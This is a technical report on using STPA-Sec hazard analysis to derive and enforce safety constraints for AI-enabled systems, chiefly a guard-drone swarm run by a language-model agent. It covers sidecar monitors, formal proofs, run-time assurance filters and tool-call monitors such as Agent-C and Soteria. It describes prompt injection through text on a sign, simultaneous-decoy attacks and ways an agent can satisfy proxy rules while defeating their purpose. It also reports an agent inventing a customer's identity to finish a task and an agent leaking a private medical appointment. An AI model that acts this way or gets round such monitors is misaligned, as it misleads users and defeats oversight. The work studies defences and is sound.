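The record is illustrative, because the exercise by Walsh and colleagues ended with attacks and mitigations. The attackers had the idea of triggering two investigations at once, so the testers need to try simultaneous decoys as well as single ones. If two drones cover for each other and the agent checks each detour separately, it may approve both.

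Testers also have to decide how many decoys are enough. If they run 300 independent trials and the agent never breaks the rule, they can say with 95% confidence that it breaks the rule in fewer than 1% of such cases. That figure may not hold under attack, because an attacker will look for cases unlike those in the tests.

### Keeping the links

The source and assumption in this record let people trace the requirement up to the losses and down to the tests. If a supplier wants to drop REQ-017 because it keeps drones from investigating noises, the links show which losses the base would risk. If the base later moves the guard post back, anyone who looks up the 10-second assumption will find that the 20-second limit no longer works.

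Engineers can keep such links in a spreadsheet for a while. But *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that even a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, so most project teams will want dedicated software.

The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body, maintains the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML). OMG's draft *STPA-Sec Example* shows how to record an analysis of a car headlamp in RAAML. Each constraint has an identifier and is linked to a hazard, and each unsafe control action is linked to the command it concerns. A loss scenario consists of a control flaw and the factors behind it. In one scenario, processing delays make the controller switch the headlamp on too late. The model links this flaw to an accidental factor, bad weather that makes the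 light change repeatedly, and to a deliberate one from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

Software can use a model like this to list every hazard that has no constraint, but it can't assess the constraints' quality. In the headlamp example, one constraint sensibly forbids the headlamp to create a covert channel, a hidden path for leaking data. Another is that the headlamp "shall NOT operate in an unpredictable and unexpected way". That constraint has an identifier and a link, but nobody could test it.

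The language's support for STPA-Sec is unfinished. On 24 April 2026, Kyle Post of Ford asked for the documentation to cover it, and the request, *Revise STPA example documentation*, was still open on 4 May.

### Requirements in three phases

REQ-017 contains details, such as the agent and its routes, that a team does not have at the start of a project. In *Conceptual Systems Security Requirements Analysis*, Span, Mailloux, Mills and Young (2018) group the steps of STPA-Sec into three phases that follow the progress of a design. The conceptual analysis runs from the system's purpose to the system-level constraints, the architectural analysis covers the control structure and control actions, and the design analysis covers controller constraints and causal scenarios. A team can use the results of each phase while it still has choices to make. The paper shares Comer and Young's aim of starting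 security analysis before engineers have fixed the design. It tests the method on a notional next-generation aerial refuelling aircraft. It calls this evaluation independent, which somewhat overstates the case because Young helped create STPA-Sec.

In a later case, Sayers, Feighery and Span applied the method to a notional small drone (*A STPA-Sec Case Study*, 2020). Two US Air Force Academy cadets did the work over a semester, with help from their instructor, drone operators and other experts. They produced functional-level security requirements, architectural-level specification criteria and design-level engineering considerations, which ranged from what the drone must do to what its designers should consider. Sayers and colleagues say that engineers can trace these requirements, build to them and verify them with confidence. The case is some evidence that beginners can use the method with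 support, but nobody built the drone, so it does not test the claim about verification.

Feighery, Reule and colleagues (2021), in *STPA-Sec Analysis for DevSecOps Reference Design*, show more fully what the phases produce. They analysed 67 control actions in a US Department of Defense pipeline for developing, securing and operating software, starting from three losses (trust, operational usefulness and critical data) and five hazards. For the action "system security monitoring", they wrote ten constraints, SC-33.1 to SC-33.10, and linked the unsafe versions of the action to hazards.

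The ten constraints are not yet specific enough to be requirements. SC-33.1 requires uninterrupted monitoring, while SC-33.7 requires monitoring to keep its use of computing resources below a threshold. The constraints don't specify the threshold or what should happen when uninterrupted monitoring would exceed it. Feighery and colleagues seem aware of this, since they list "actual, meaningful requirements" and concrete values as future work. R-2 would also be too vague if the team had not defined "covers".

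### What the system must never do

Requirements usually describe what a system must do, such as navigate to within a certain distance of a target. The analysis of the swarm mostly produced constraints on what the system must not do. When the team inverts the 11 unsafe control actions for alerts and detours, nine become "must not" statements.

Fasano and Silva (2026) argue in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that autonomous systems need these negative requirements as a formal part of the contract. Their Naval Postgraduate School report concerns uncrewed undersea vehicles, which may operate for long periods out of reach of their operators. Acoustic links carry little data and often drop out, and satellite links do not work at depth.

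An operator can stop a supervised vehicle from entering a restricted area, even if nobody wrote that rule down. Fasano and Silva argue that an unsupervised vehicle needs the rule in advance. Its developers can't specify the right action for every situation, because a learned component's behaviour depends on its training data and may change after retraining, but they can list some actions that would be unacceptable whatever the component has learned. Fasano and Silva's examples include entering restricted areas, exceeding the vehicle's authority to engage a target, and coming too close to undersea infrastructure. They also want conditions for abandoning the mission, such as degraded sensors.

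They define a negative requirement as something the system must not do "under any conditions". This works for some prohibitions but would be a mistake for many STPA-Sec constraints. For instance, REQ-017 would stop the drones from ever investigating anything if it didn't include its condition about cover.

Prohibitions alone also can't describe a useful system. A swarm that stays on the ground will never leave its route, send a false alert or hit a tree, but intruders could get in. A-1 and R-1, the two entries about commands that the agent fails to give, must therefore become positive requirements. Fasano and Silva keep positive requirements for this reason and object only to relying on them alone.

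The source of the negative requirements is less clear. Fasano and Silva want each one to trace to a specific hazard, legal limit or operational risk, and name hazard analysis, mission analysis, legal review and ethical assessment as sources. They give no step-by-step procedure for the hazard analysis, and their report mentions neither STPA nor STAMP. STPA-Sec would fill this gap fairly well, because its unsafe control actions already contain the prohibited action, the conditions and the link to a hazard.

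### The sidecar

Fasano and Silva propose keeping the negative requirements in separate software. In their design, the mission software, which plans routes and makes decisions, runs in the main container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A second container, the *sidecar*, holds the prohibitions as executable rules and prevents the mission software from carrying out decisions that break them.

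Developers can then retrain or replace the mission software without changing the rules. After each change, testers check the new version against the same list of prohibitions, using realistic scenarios and deliberately introduced faults. Fasano and Silva think this would also help commanders, who would need to understand the vehicle's limits rather than how its AI works.

Fasano and Silva extend the separation to the contract. They suggest giving the sidecar to a different contractor, or at least giving it a separate line in the contract, because a company paid for mission performance has a reason to loosen limits that get in the way. The programme manager would certify the rules separately from tests of the vehicle's performance. They also advise against leaving the rules only in a supplier's proprietary code, where the government could lose sight of them as the system changes.

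With the sidecar, the record for REQ-017 would list the sidecar instead of the agent as the responsible component. The sidecar would need data on which stretches each camera has observed. It needs its own connection to the drones' position and camera data, because if it got this information from the agent, it would be relying on the component it is supposed to check.

Retraining does not alter the rules, but people would still have to update them for a new restricted area or a different guard post. The design allows them to make and audit these updates separately.

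Nobody has yet shown that the arrangement works. Fasano and Silva apply it on paper to a representative undersea programme and acknowledge that they did not validate the framework on a real one. The report gives reasons to try a sidecar but does not measure how many bad decisions it would stop or what it would cost.

### From commander's intent to a theorem

Rules in a sidecar can still contradict each other or leave loopholes. Chin, Brooks and colleagues (2018), including Young, developed a method called STORM (System-Theoretic and Technical Operational Risk Management) that addresses this by combining STPA-Sec with mathematical proof. Analysts write the STPA-Sec constraints in an access-control logic, a formal language for reasoning about who may issue which orders.

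The central rule of such logics is short. For a person or program *P* and a command *c*:

(*P* controls *c*) and (*P* says *c*) together imply *c*

"*P* controls *c*" means that the policy authorises *P* to give the command, and "*P* says *c*" means that the command really comes from *P*. The system may act on "return to base" if the operator controls the command and says it, but not if only a stranger, who does not control it, says it.

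The analysts build these policies into a *secure state machine*, a model of the system's possible states and the commands that move it between them. The machine carries out an action if and only if someone with the necessary authority has given an authenticated command. The analysts prove this with HOL4, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Chin, Brooks and colleagues demonstrated STORM on a drone's payload controller, and report that it also worked for software that loads memory on F-16 aircraft and for a networked thermostat.

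Chin, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *A STORM-AI Primer with an Operationally Representative Example*, extend the method to systems that may contain AI. Young is again a co-author. The aim is to preserve the commander's intent all the way from a description of the mission to a specification of how the hardware behaves. The method does this through four models:

1. The mission model describes the mission.
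2. The protection model covers the control of losses.
3. The security model is the secure state machine.
4. The behaviour model is a higher-level state machine of what the system does.

Each pair of models comes with evidence for the people who have to accept the remaining risk. For AI agents, STORM-AI adds a framework called PAGE, which describes an agent by its percepts, actions, goals and environment. For example, the swarm's agent has detections and position reports as percepts, and calls to the tool server as actions. This gives the analysts a list of actions to write access rules for.

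The worked example is the FQ-X, a fictitious uncrewed aircraft that fights alongside crewed ones, in a scenario set in the Taiwan Strait. Chin and colleagues report that they verified all the security properties in HOL4, and they publish the complete set of FQ-X theories so that others can check the proofs. Because the aircraft is fictitious, no one can compare the models with a real one.

The access rule would help protect the swarm against a forged command, but less so against an injected prompt. If text on a sign causes the agent to send a drone away from the fence, both conditions still hold, because the call to the tool server comes from the agent and the policy allows the agent to give such commands. To stop the drone, the policy also needs a condition about the situation, such as the one in REQ-017.

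Chin and colleagues want their method to give mission systems the predictability and proportionality that international humanitarian law requires. A proof about authority can help establish who was entitled to order an attack, but it does not supply the facts and judgements needed to decide whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.

### Maritime missions in Event-B

Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues at the University of Southampton, working with the defence company Thales, took a different approach to proof. *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems* applies Howard's SE-STPA to software that plans joint missions for uncrewed boats, underwater vehicles and aircraft. The vehicles in this case could not avoid collisions by themselves, so safety depended heavily on the plans.

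Event-B, the modelling language they used, describes a system through variables and events. Each event has a guard, a condition that must hold before the event can happen. The modeller also writes invariants, statements that must always be true. The software then generates small theorems to prove, including that each event preserves each invariant.

Trying to prove these theorems can expose a problem in the requirements. Dghaym and colleagues wanted a mission to start only when the assigned vehicles had the minimum capabilities for its tasks. They first wrote this as an invariant:

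mission started ⇒ required capabilities ⊆ capabilities of the assigned vehicles

If the planner may take a vehicle off its task during the mission, the condition can become false, so the proof fails. They concluded that the condition should then be a guard on starting the mission. Somebody still has to decide whether a mission should continue after losing a vehicle it needed at the start. The question might never have come up with an ordinary written requirement.

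The hazard analysis produced further requirements. The command "generate plan" is hazardous if the plan has waypoints in a no-go zone, so the software must not approve such a plan or send it to a vehicle. Dghaym and colleagues assigned this check to a *policing function*, which is independent of the software that writes the plans. They modelled it first for a collection of plans, then in more detail for a single plan and zone. Developers can replace the planning algorithm and keep the same check, a separation much like that of Fasano and Silva's sidecar. Dghaym's group at Southampton, however, went on to write the mission software in Python and test it with one vehicle each in the air, on the surface and underwater.

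For security, they examined the link between the planner and the ground stations that control the vehicles. Each station should hold and learn only the plans meant for it. They modelled the link with and without encryption. One of the theorems was impossible to prove without encryption, because an intruder could read a plan in transit. With encryption, the intruder could still intercept the message but could not read it without the key.

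One requirement, that the software process only expected messages in the correct format, did not fit into the Event-B model, so the researchers left it to the programmers. They also traced requirements to the models by hand, and the wording of one requirement changed. The original wording was that commands "must be continuously authenticated", with unique tokens as an example. The later version required commands to carry unique tokens, and the model implements it with encryption. Continuous authentication, unique tokens and encryption are three different things, and a tool that kept the original wording next to the model might have made the change more obvious.

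### What the proofs leave open

A proof in HOL4 or Event-B shows that a model of the design obeys the written constraints in every situation the model allows. This is a much stronger result than 300 successful trials with decoys, which cover only 300 situations. A proof is particularly useful for rare combinations of events that testers would not think to try.

But the written constraint may be the wrong one. The Southampton hazard is worded in terms of waypoints in no-go zones, and a vehicle can cross a zone on the straight line between two permitted waypoints. A check that followed the wording exactly would approve the plan, and the proof would still be correct. Their work on the radio link has a similar gap. They list traffic analysis, in which an adversary studies the pattern of messages, as a threat, and their response is encryption. Encryption hides the content of the messages, but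 not necessarily their number or when the planner sends them. Proof can't replace the earlier work with operators and security specialists, who are the people likely to notice such gaps.

The finished software may also differ from the model. Dghaym and colleagues translated their models into Python by hand, so a coding error could reintroduce a fault that the proof had ruled out.

Learned components add a further difficulty because nobody can write down exactly what they will do. If a model of the swarm assumes that the vision model detects every person in view, a computer may well prove that an alert always follows. The proof stops applying as soon as the real vision model misses a crouching person.

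For some constraints, the team can avoid this assumption by letting the learned component do anything in the model. The policing function works this way, since it rejects a forbidden plan whatever software wrote it. A checker for REQ-017 could do the same with the agent's detours, provided that the reports about the cameras are accurate. The method does not help with a missed intruder, because a checker that blocks actions can't produce a missing alert. In that case the proof has to rely on a measured detection rate, which belongs in the alert requirement's record as an assumption, with a link to the tests.

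## Enforcing the constraints on a running system

A checker that rejects forbidden commands helps the base only if it runs alongside the real drones and acts before a bad command takes effect. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*: a monitor, separate from the controller, checks the system's state and the controller's proposed commands, and changes or blocks any command that would break a constraint. Fasano and Silva's sidecar is one way to package such a monitor, and the command limiters on the XQ-58A are a simpler version.

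The monitor only has to apply a rule to a few facts about the drone. Because it doesn't have to fly the drone well, recognise intruders or plan a patrol, engineers can keep it small enough to test and prove correct with ordinary methods. It still fails if the rule is wrong or if it can't get the facts it needs.

### Filters, switches and latches

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) divides run-time assurance into filtering, switching and latched forms. Suppose a drone is flying towards the edge of the base at 12 m/s.

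- A *filtering* monitor changes the command as little as possible, perhaps by cutting the speed to 5 m/s.
- A *switching* monitor replaces the command with a manoeuvre that engineers prepared in advance, such as a turn back towards the base, and then returns control to the learned pilot.
- A *latched* monitor takes over for longer and gives control back only when some stated condition holds, for example when the operator releases the drone.

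A filter interrupts the mission least, but it needs a mathematical model of how the drone responds to commands. A switch can work with only one manoeuvre, which engineers can test thoroughly. However, when the drone is near the threshold, control may pass back and forth between the pilot and the monitor. A latch prevents this but keeps the drone away from its patrol for longer.

An attacker may want to trigger the latch by feeding a drone a false position, because the monitor itself would then leave part of the fence unwatched. The monitor is a controller, like a tool server that can refuse calls, so analysts should take it through the third step too. One entry for the swarm would be "Monitor sends a drone home when no other drone covers its stretch [H-4]".

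### A neural-network wingman

Hobbs works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The paper is a design study for a hypothetical flight test named Have Leash. In the test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet, both of which have room for a safety pilot.

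The design has several layers of protection. A filter corrects the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence, a software-defined boundary. An envelope protection monitor watches quantities such as speed and the load on the airframe, and switches control to the safety pilot if any exceeds its limit. The pilot can also take over at any time.

The analysts began with five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. They listed six hazards and a constraint for each:

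1. The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain.
2. It loses control.
3. It leaves the allowed airspace.
4. It manoeuvres so aggressively that it harms the pilot or exceeds structural limits.
5. It does not keep its data until somebody can download them.
6. It does not carry out the planned operations.

The filter's own job covers only the first and third of these, so most of the constraints depend on something else.

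The appendix lists 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements, and 42 of each concern information that the lead aircraft sends to the wingman. For most of the values the lead reports, such as its position, speed and remaining fuel, Hobbs and colleagues consider separately what happens if the value is wrong and if it is missing. The resulting requirements are much the same each time: inspect the instruments, check that the value is plausible, and follow a contingency plan. The network's own output accounts for only four unsafe control actions and five requirements. The data-link requirements still matter, because the filter needs an aircraft's position to keep the wingman away from it.

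Some of the other requirements are more informative:

- If the network stops sending commands, the filter should use the last one it received.
- If the filter can't find a safe command, it must tell the pilot, and control passes to the pilot automatically.
- The filter's output must use the units that the next component expects, because a speed in feet per second would be badly wrong if that component read it as knots.

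The analysis also led the team to add signals to the design, including one that shows the crew whether the filter or the pilot is controlling the aircraft.

The network and the filter use the same position reports, so an error in a report may affect both, even if their software is independent. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window, as a separate check. They list a malicious actor taking control of an aircraft as a possible cause of the hazards, but they assume that the test itself takes place without adversaries. Analysts using STPA-Sec would have to drop that assumption and work out who could falsify the reports. The swarm has nobody on board to look out, so its monitor would need a second source of position data.

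The study also has four *soft constraints*, which the filter does not enforce. One requires the wingman to keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail when within 500 feet of the lead. Another keeps the wingman out of the lead's jet wash. A quick pass through the jet wash may do no harm, but an aircraft that lingers there can lose control. The designers therefore penalise violations in training and let the safety pilot decide when to intervene. This is reasonable with a pilot on board, but one operator supervising a swarm could not make such decisions for every drone. Each soft constraint would then need a firm limit, such as the maximum number of seconds a violation may last.

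### How the filter chooses a command

The filter starts from the command that the network wants, *d*, and looks for the nearest command, *u*, that satisfies every constraint. For each constraint, engineers first define a safety margin *h*, which depends on the state *x* of the aircraft, such as its position and speed. The margin is zero or positive when the state is safe. The filter then solves this problem many times a second:

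minimise ‖*u* − *d*‖² subject to L_f *h* + L_g *h* · *u* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

The expression ‖*u* − *d*‖² is the squared distance between the two commands. If the network's command already satisfies the constraint, the distance is zero and the filter passes the command on unchanged.

The rest needs a model of how the state changes, in the form *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes what the aircraft does without any command and *g* describes the effect of the command *u*.

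- L_f *h* is the rate at which the margin changes because of *f*.
- L_g *h* · *u* is the rate at which the command changes the margin.
- α is a function that the engineers choose. It must be zero when the margin is zero and increase as the margin grows.

The first two terms sum to the rate at which the margin is changing. The constraint, which engineers call a *barrier constraint*, therefore lets the margin shrink no faster than α(*h*). Far from the boundary, α(*h*) is large and the network can do almost anything. At the boundary, α(*h*) is zero, so the margin is not allowed to shrink.

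### A geofence at 100 metres

As a simple example, suppose a drone flies along a straight line towards a fence 100 m from its starting point. Let *p* be its distance from that point in metres, so the margin is *h* = 100 − *p*. Assume that the command *u* is the outward speed and that the drone reaches any commanded speed at once.

Without a command the drone stays where it is, so L_f *h* = 0. Each metre per second of outward speed shrinks the margin by one metre per second, so L_g *h* = −1. If the engineers choose α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the barrier constraint becomes:

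−*u* + 0.5(100 − *p*) ≥ 0, or *u* ≤ 0.5(100 − *p*)

At 90 m, the drone may fly outward at no more than 5 m/s. If the network commands 12 m/s, the filter sends 5, because 5 is the permitted speed closest to 12. It would not change a command of 3 m/s or any command to fly back. At 98 m the limit is 1 m/s, and at the fence it is zero. If wind pushes the drone out to 104 m, the limit becomes −2 m/s, so the drone must fly back at 2 m/s or faster.

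The factor of 0.5 determines how early the filter intervenes. With a factor of 2, the drone could fly at 20 m/s when it was 10 m from the fence, but would then have to slow down much more sharply. Either value is mathematically valid if the drone can change speed instantly.

### A drone that cannot stop in time

Real drones can't do that. Suppose a drone at 90 m is flying outward at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, which is 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 m. It has 10 m left, so it will stop 2.5 m beyond the fence even if the filter makes it brake immediately. Half a second of delay before it brakes would add another 5 m.

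At 90 m, the drone still satisfies the written constraint, "the drone must stay within 100 m", but it may be moving outward too fast to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem with two aircraft. A wingman at exactly the minimum separation is within the rule, but if it is closing too fast, no command can prevent a violation a moment later. They therefore distinguish the constraint as written from a stricter one, which permits only states from which some available command can keep the aircraft safe.

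For the drone, the stricter margin subtracts the braking distance:

*h* = 100 − *p* − *v*²/8

Here *v* is the outward speed. At 90 m and 10 m/s, *h* is −2.5, so the filter treats the state as unsafe even though the drone is inside the fence. The highest safe speed at that point is about 8.9 m/s. The command is now an acceleration *a*, and the same derivation with the same α gives *a* ≤ −4 + 2*h*/*v*. A drone flying at 10 m/s may accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s² when it is 60 m from its starting point. At 80 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 87.5 m at the full 4 m/s².

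The same mistake can appear in requirements. One requirement in the Have Leash appendix is that when a crew turns the filter off and on again in flight, the interface must check whether the aircraft is already violating the geofence or the safe separation. The drone at 90 m would pass this check and then leave the base. A better version of the check, elsewhere in the paper, requires the aircraft to start far enough from the geofence that the filter can still prevent a violation. A team that inverts a hazard such as "drone leaves the base" will get the weaker wording, so somebody who knows how the drone brakes has to review the result.

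Constraints can also conflict, leaving the filter with no command that satisfies all of them. For instance, a drone near the fence may have another drone approaching from inside the base. In Have Leash, the safety pilot handles such cases. The swarm's designers would need to decide in advance which constraint the filter may break, and they could sensibly base that decision on the owners' ranking of losses. If loss of life ranks first, crossing the fence for a few seconds is better than a collision above the guard post.

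### Rules for an agent that calls tools

A language-model agent issues commands as separate calls to tools, such as "send this message" or "move this drone". A monitor can check each call before it runs, together with the record of earlier calls, and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. A filter that works by reducing speed does not apply here, because these calls have no speed to reduce.

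*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to find the rules for such a monitor. In its example, an agent that can list events, change an event and send email resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as the user wants, but mentions the appointment in its email to the colleague. This disclosure happens even though nobody attacks the agent and each tool works.

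To get from this example to a rule, the analysts first derive the losses from what the stakeholders value, as in the handbook. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so another loss is a late notice. The analysts then ask which behaviour of the system could cause each loss, and write requirements. This is a shortened form of STPA, because Doshi and colleagues do not draw a control structure or go through the four types of unsafe control action.

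| Requirement | Rule that software can enforce |
|---|---|
| Notices contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it | The details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, as is anything derived from them. An email must not contain data that are private to its recipient |
| The agent promptly tells the other attendees about any change | After each change to an event, the very next step is one email to every attendee |

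The first rule restricts where data may flow, and the second restricts the order of tool calls. Much of the work is in restating each constraint as a condition that software can check. Software cannot reliably recognise "private information", but it can look up who is attending an event. The colleague is not on the attendee list for the medical appointment, so the rule protects the appointment's title even if no one considered illness when writing the rule.

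To apply the first rule, the monitor needs a way to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling every tool with its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The monitor can then sort tool calls into four groups: those it always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without confirmation, and those a person must confirm. The last group should be small, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them out of habit.

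Rules of this kind can conflict. One cautious policy in the paper would block all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. An agent that had to read the calendar to find the clash could never send the notice that the second rule requires. The swarm team would face a similar problem if it labelled everything from the cameras as untrusted and forbade the agent to act on untrusted data. This would stop an injected prompt on a sign, but the drones would also ignore intruders. The team could instead pass the agent only the type, place and score of each detection, and withhold any text that the cameras capture.

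The evidence for the approach is thin so far. Doshi and colleagues modelled the tools, labels and rules in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches for counterexamples. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were included. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify people under the rules. The search covered every sequence up to a fixed length, in a model that assumes the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues left a monitor that intercepts a real agent's calls to future work.

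### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Other researchers have built such monitors and measured how they affect the agent's work. Their rules came from the policy documents of customer-service and office benchmarks, not from STPA. The results therefore help to estimate how much enforcement would hinder an agent, but not how good the constraints from a hazard analysis would be.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. A typical rule is that a shop's agent may open an order only after it has looked up a customer by email and found that the order belongs to that customer. Before each tool call, a program that solves logical formulas checks whether the call would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the language model generate another call.

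Agents using Agent-C followed the written rules in every test. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of the retail tasks within the rules, up from 76.5%, and GPT-5 completed 73.6%, up from 71.0%. In 17 retail tasks with a malicious user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request about 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, took 44% longer per task on average with Agent-C. Enforcement may have other drawbacks that the completion figures don't show. Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent obeyed the rules, so the figures leave out tasks that the unrestricted agent finished by breaking them.

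He, Desai and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of completion in *SOTERIA*. In their system, Soteria, the language model first writes a plan in a small formal language, and a verifier checks it against the rules before the agent calls any tool. In one example, the plan cancels an airline booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown, and the verifier sends it back for repair. A monitor also checks every call while the agent works. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan to find another way forward.

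The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested.

| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrails | Completed without a violation, no guardrails | Completed with Soteria | API cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Long computer tasks (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

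The verified plan helped the agent complete more airline and retail tasks than it did with no rules. On the long computer tasks, which involve files, documents and the command line, the agent finished 13 of 43 without guardrails but broke rules in 8 of those 13. With Soteria it finished 8, all within the rules. Soteria therefore leaves an owner who cares only about finished tasks with five fewer, but an owner who can't accept violations gets 8 usable results instead of 5.

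These results depend on the monitor. In a test with a smaller model on the airline tasks, verified plans alone left violations in 20% of the tasks, because a plan may fail full verification and the agent may not follow its plan. He and colleagues needed only a few hours per benchmark to write 24 to 41 rules, with a language model producing the first draft. However, they also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A team using a monitor at a real base would want to find such mistakes earlier.

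*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results using a language model as the monitor instead of exact rules. On the retail tasks, the monitor for one agent caught 94% of the calls that broke the policy, but that agent completed fewer than 1% of the tasks without a violation. A task contains many calls, and a single bad one that gets through is enough to disqualify it. Agents also rarely found an acceptable alternative after the monitor blocked them. Across all the tests, the extra checking and planning used between 2 and 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

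These results come from two small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and the same model acted as both agent and monitor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, gives this evidence its lowest certainty rating. The evidence is too weak to show that enforcement ruins agents in general. Together, the studies suggest that exact rules work better than checks by a second language model, and that an agent needs help to recover from a blocked call.

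Exact rules are hard to write, though. Dantas and colleagues identify translating requirements into formal rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models kept the intended meaning in only about 25% to 34% of their translations into a formal planning language. Kamath's group got better results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The retail rules it wrote performed as well as the handwritten ones in a test with one small model, but a short, clear store policy is probably easy to translate.

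### What a monitor can check

He et al. wrote rules only for the parts of each policy that are "enforceable over the tool-call trace", which is the record of calls, inputs and results. A system that follows all of these rules may still violate other parts of the policy. Similarly, only some of the swarm's constraints can be enforced using such a trace.

| Constraint | What the monitor must know | Can it check? |
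|---|---|---|
| A drone must be able to stop inside the fence | Position, speed and braking rate | Yes |
| The agent orders a drone off its route only if others will cover its stretch (REQ-017) | Camera logs and the other drones' routes | Yes, if the other drones keep to their routes |
| The agent sends one alert within 2 seconds of a detection that scores at least 0.7 and has no friendly tag | Detections, tag readings and the time | Yes |
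| The agent does not issue an alert when no unauthorised person is at the perimeter (from A-2) | Who is really there | No |
| The agent investigates a signal that could be an intruder when no camera covers the place (from R-1) | What could have caused the signal | No |

The third row shows that a monitor can do more than block commands. If 2 seconds pass without an alert, it can send a standard one itself, since it already has the detection and the location. But like the agent, it won't react to an intruder whom the vision model scores below 0.7.

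To enforce the constraints in the last two rows, the monitor would have to make the same judgement it is supposed to check. It could confirm that the swarm has correctly identified somebody as hostile only if it recognised hostile people better than the vision model does, and engineers who could build such a monitor should use it as the vision model. A second model trained on different data may catch some of the first one's errors, but an adversarial patch may fool both, and neither can give the kind of guarantee that a position check can.

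Teams therefore often replace the judgement with something easier to check. A friendly tag stands in for "this person belongs here", and the attendee list stands in for "this is not private". These substitutes can be satisfied even when the original condition is not. In one of Sah and colleagues' retail runs without a monitor, a customer hesitated to give identifying details, and the agent made up the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The lookup tool accepted these details and the agent completed the task, although nobody had verified the customer. Agent-C's rule about orders requires a successful lookup that matches the order, but an agent could satisfy it by guessing the real owner's email address. Agent-C also has a tool for recording the customer's approval of a change. A monitor can confirm that the agent used this tool, but not that the customer agreed.

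Sah and colleagues propose a stricter check, in which the monitor rejects any identifier that does not appear in the results of earlier tool calls. This check needs no judgement and would stop the agent from, for example, using an invented order number. Each such substitute also gives an attacker a new target, just as an intruder could copy the printed tags. In the fourth step, analysts should therefore also ask how somebody could satisfy the rule and still cause the loss.

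When no good substitute exists, the team can constrain what happens after the judgement. No monitor can check whether the person at the fence is hostile, but it can easily check that no armed patrol leaves until a guard has looked at the picture. A false alert then takes a minute of the guard's time, if alerts are few enough that the guard still looks carefully.

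## What learned components do to the method

An analyst can write "a drone must be able to stop inside the fence" without knowing what software flies the drone. The constraint depends on where the fence is and how hard the drone can brake. If the base replaces a hand-written autopilot with a neural network, and later upgrades that network, the constraint stays the same.

The main reason to use STPA-Sec on an AI-enabled system is that losses, hazards and most unsafe control actions describe the mission, whereas a test score describes only the version of the model that was tested. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three very different kinds of learned component and found that the third step, which identifies unsafe control actions, needed very little modification.

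STPA-Sec becomes harder to apply when analysts need to know about the learned component itself, such as why it would give a bad command, how often, or which commands it can give.

### A process model that nobody can read

An engineer could look up the Mars lander software's record of whether the spacecraft had landed, but a trained network may have nothing that corresponds to "an intruder is at the fence", or may represent it across thousands of numbers.

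Some learned components are less opaque. The sepsis alarm that Rismani and colleagues studied uses linear regression, which multiplies each clinical variable by a weight and adds up the results, so an engineer can read the weights. A team should therefore ask whether a simpler model would be adequate before working out how to analyse a complicated one.

STPA can be applied to models that really are opaque because it has always dealt with human controllers, whose process models can't be inspected either. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* makes this comparison. An analyst can ask what an operator would have to believe for a bad command to seem right, and what could produce that belief. The same questions work for the swarm's agent, which might withhold an alert because its record shows the intruder as friendly. That record might come from a copied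 tag, an old detection or text in a picture. The team can write a constraint against each of these causes without knowing how the network represents "friendly".

The comparison with human controllers has limits. Analysts have a lifetime of experience in how people misread situations, but it may not help them predict a model's errors. A vision model, for example, may miss an intruder because of a shirt pattern that no guard would notice. The paper adds that AI systems may also differ from people in their speed and in the scale on which they could deceive. However, engineers can show a model the same scene 10,000 times and change one detail each time, which isn't practical with a guard. Experiments can therefore provide some of the information that interviews provide about human controllers.

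The people who supervise an AI system also have a process model, and theirs is easier to examine. According to the same paper, a supervisor may be wrong about the goal the system learned in training, overestimate or underestimate what the system can do, or fail to notice that conditions no longer match the training data. The swarm team could ask the operator how well the vision model works in fog and compare the answer with the test results.

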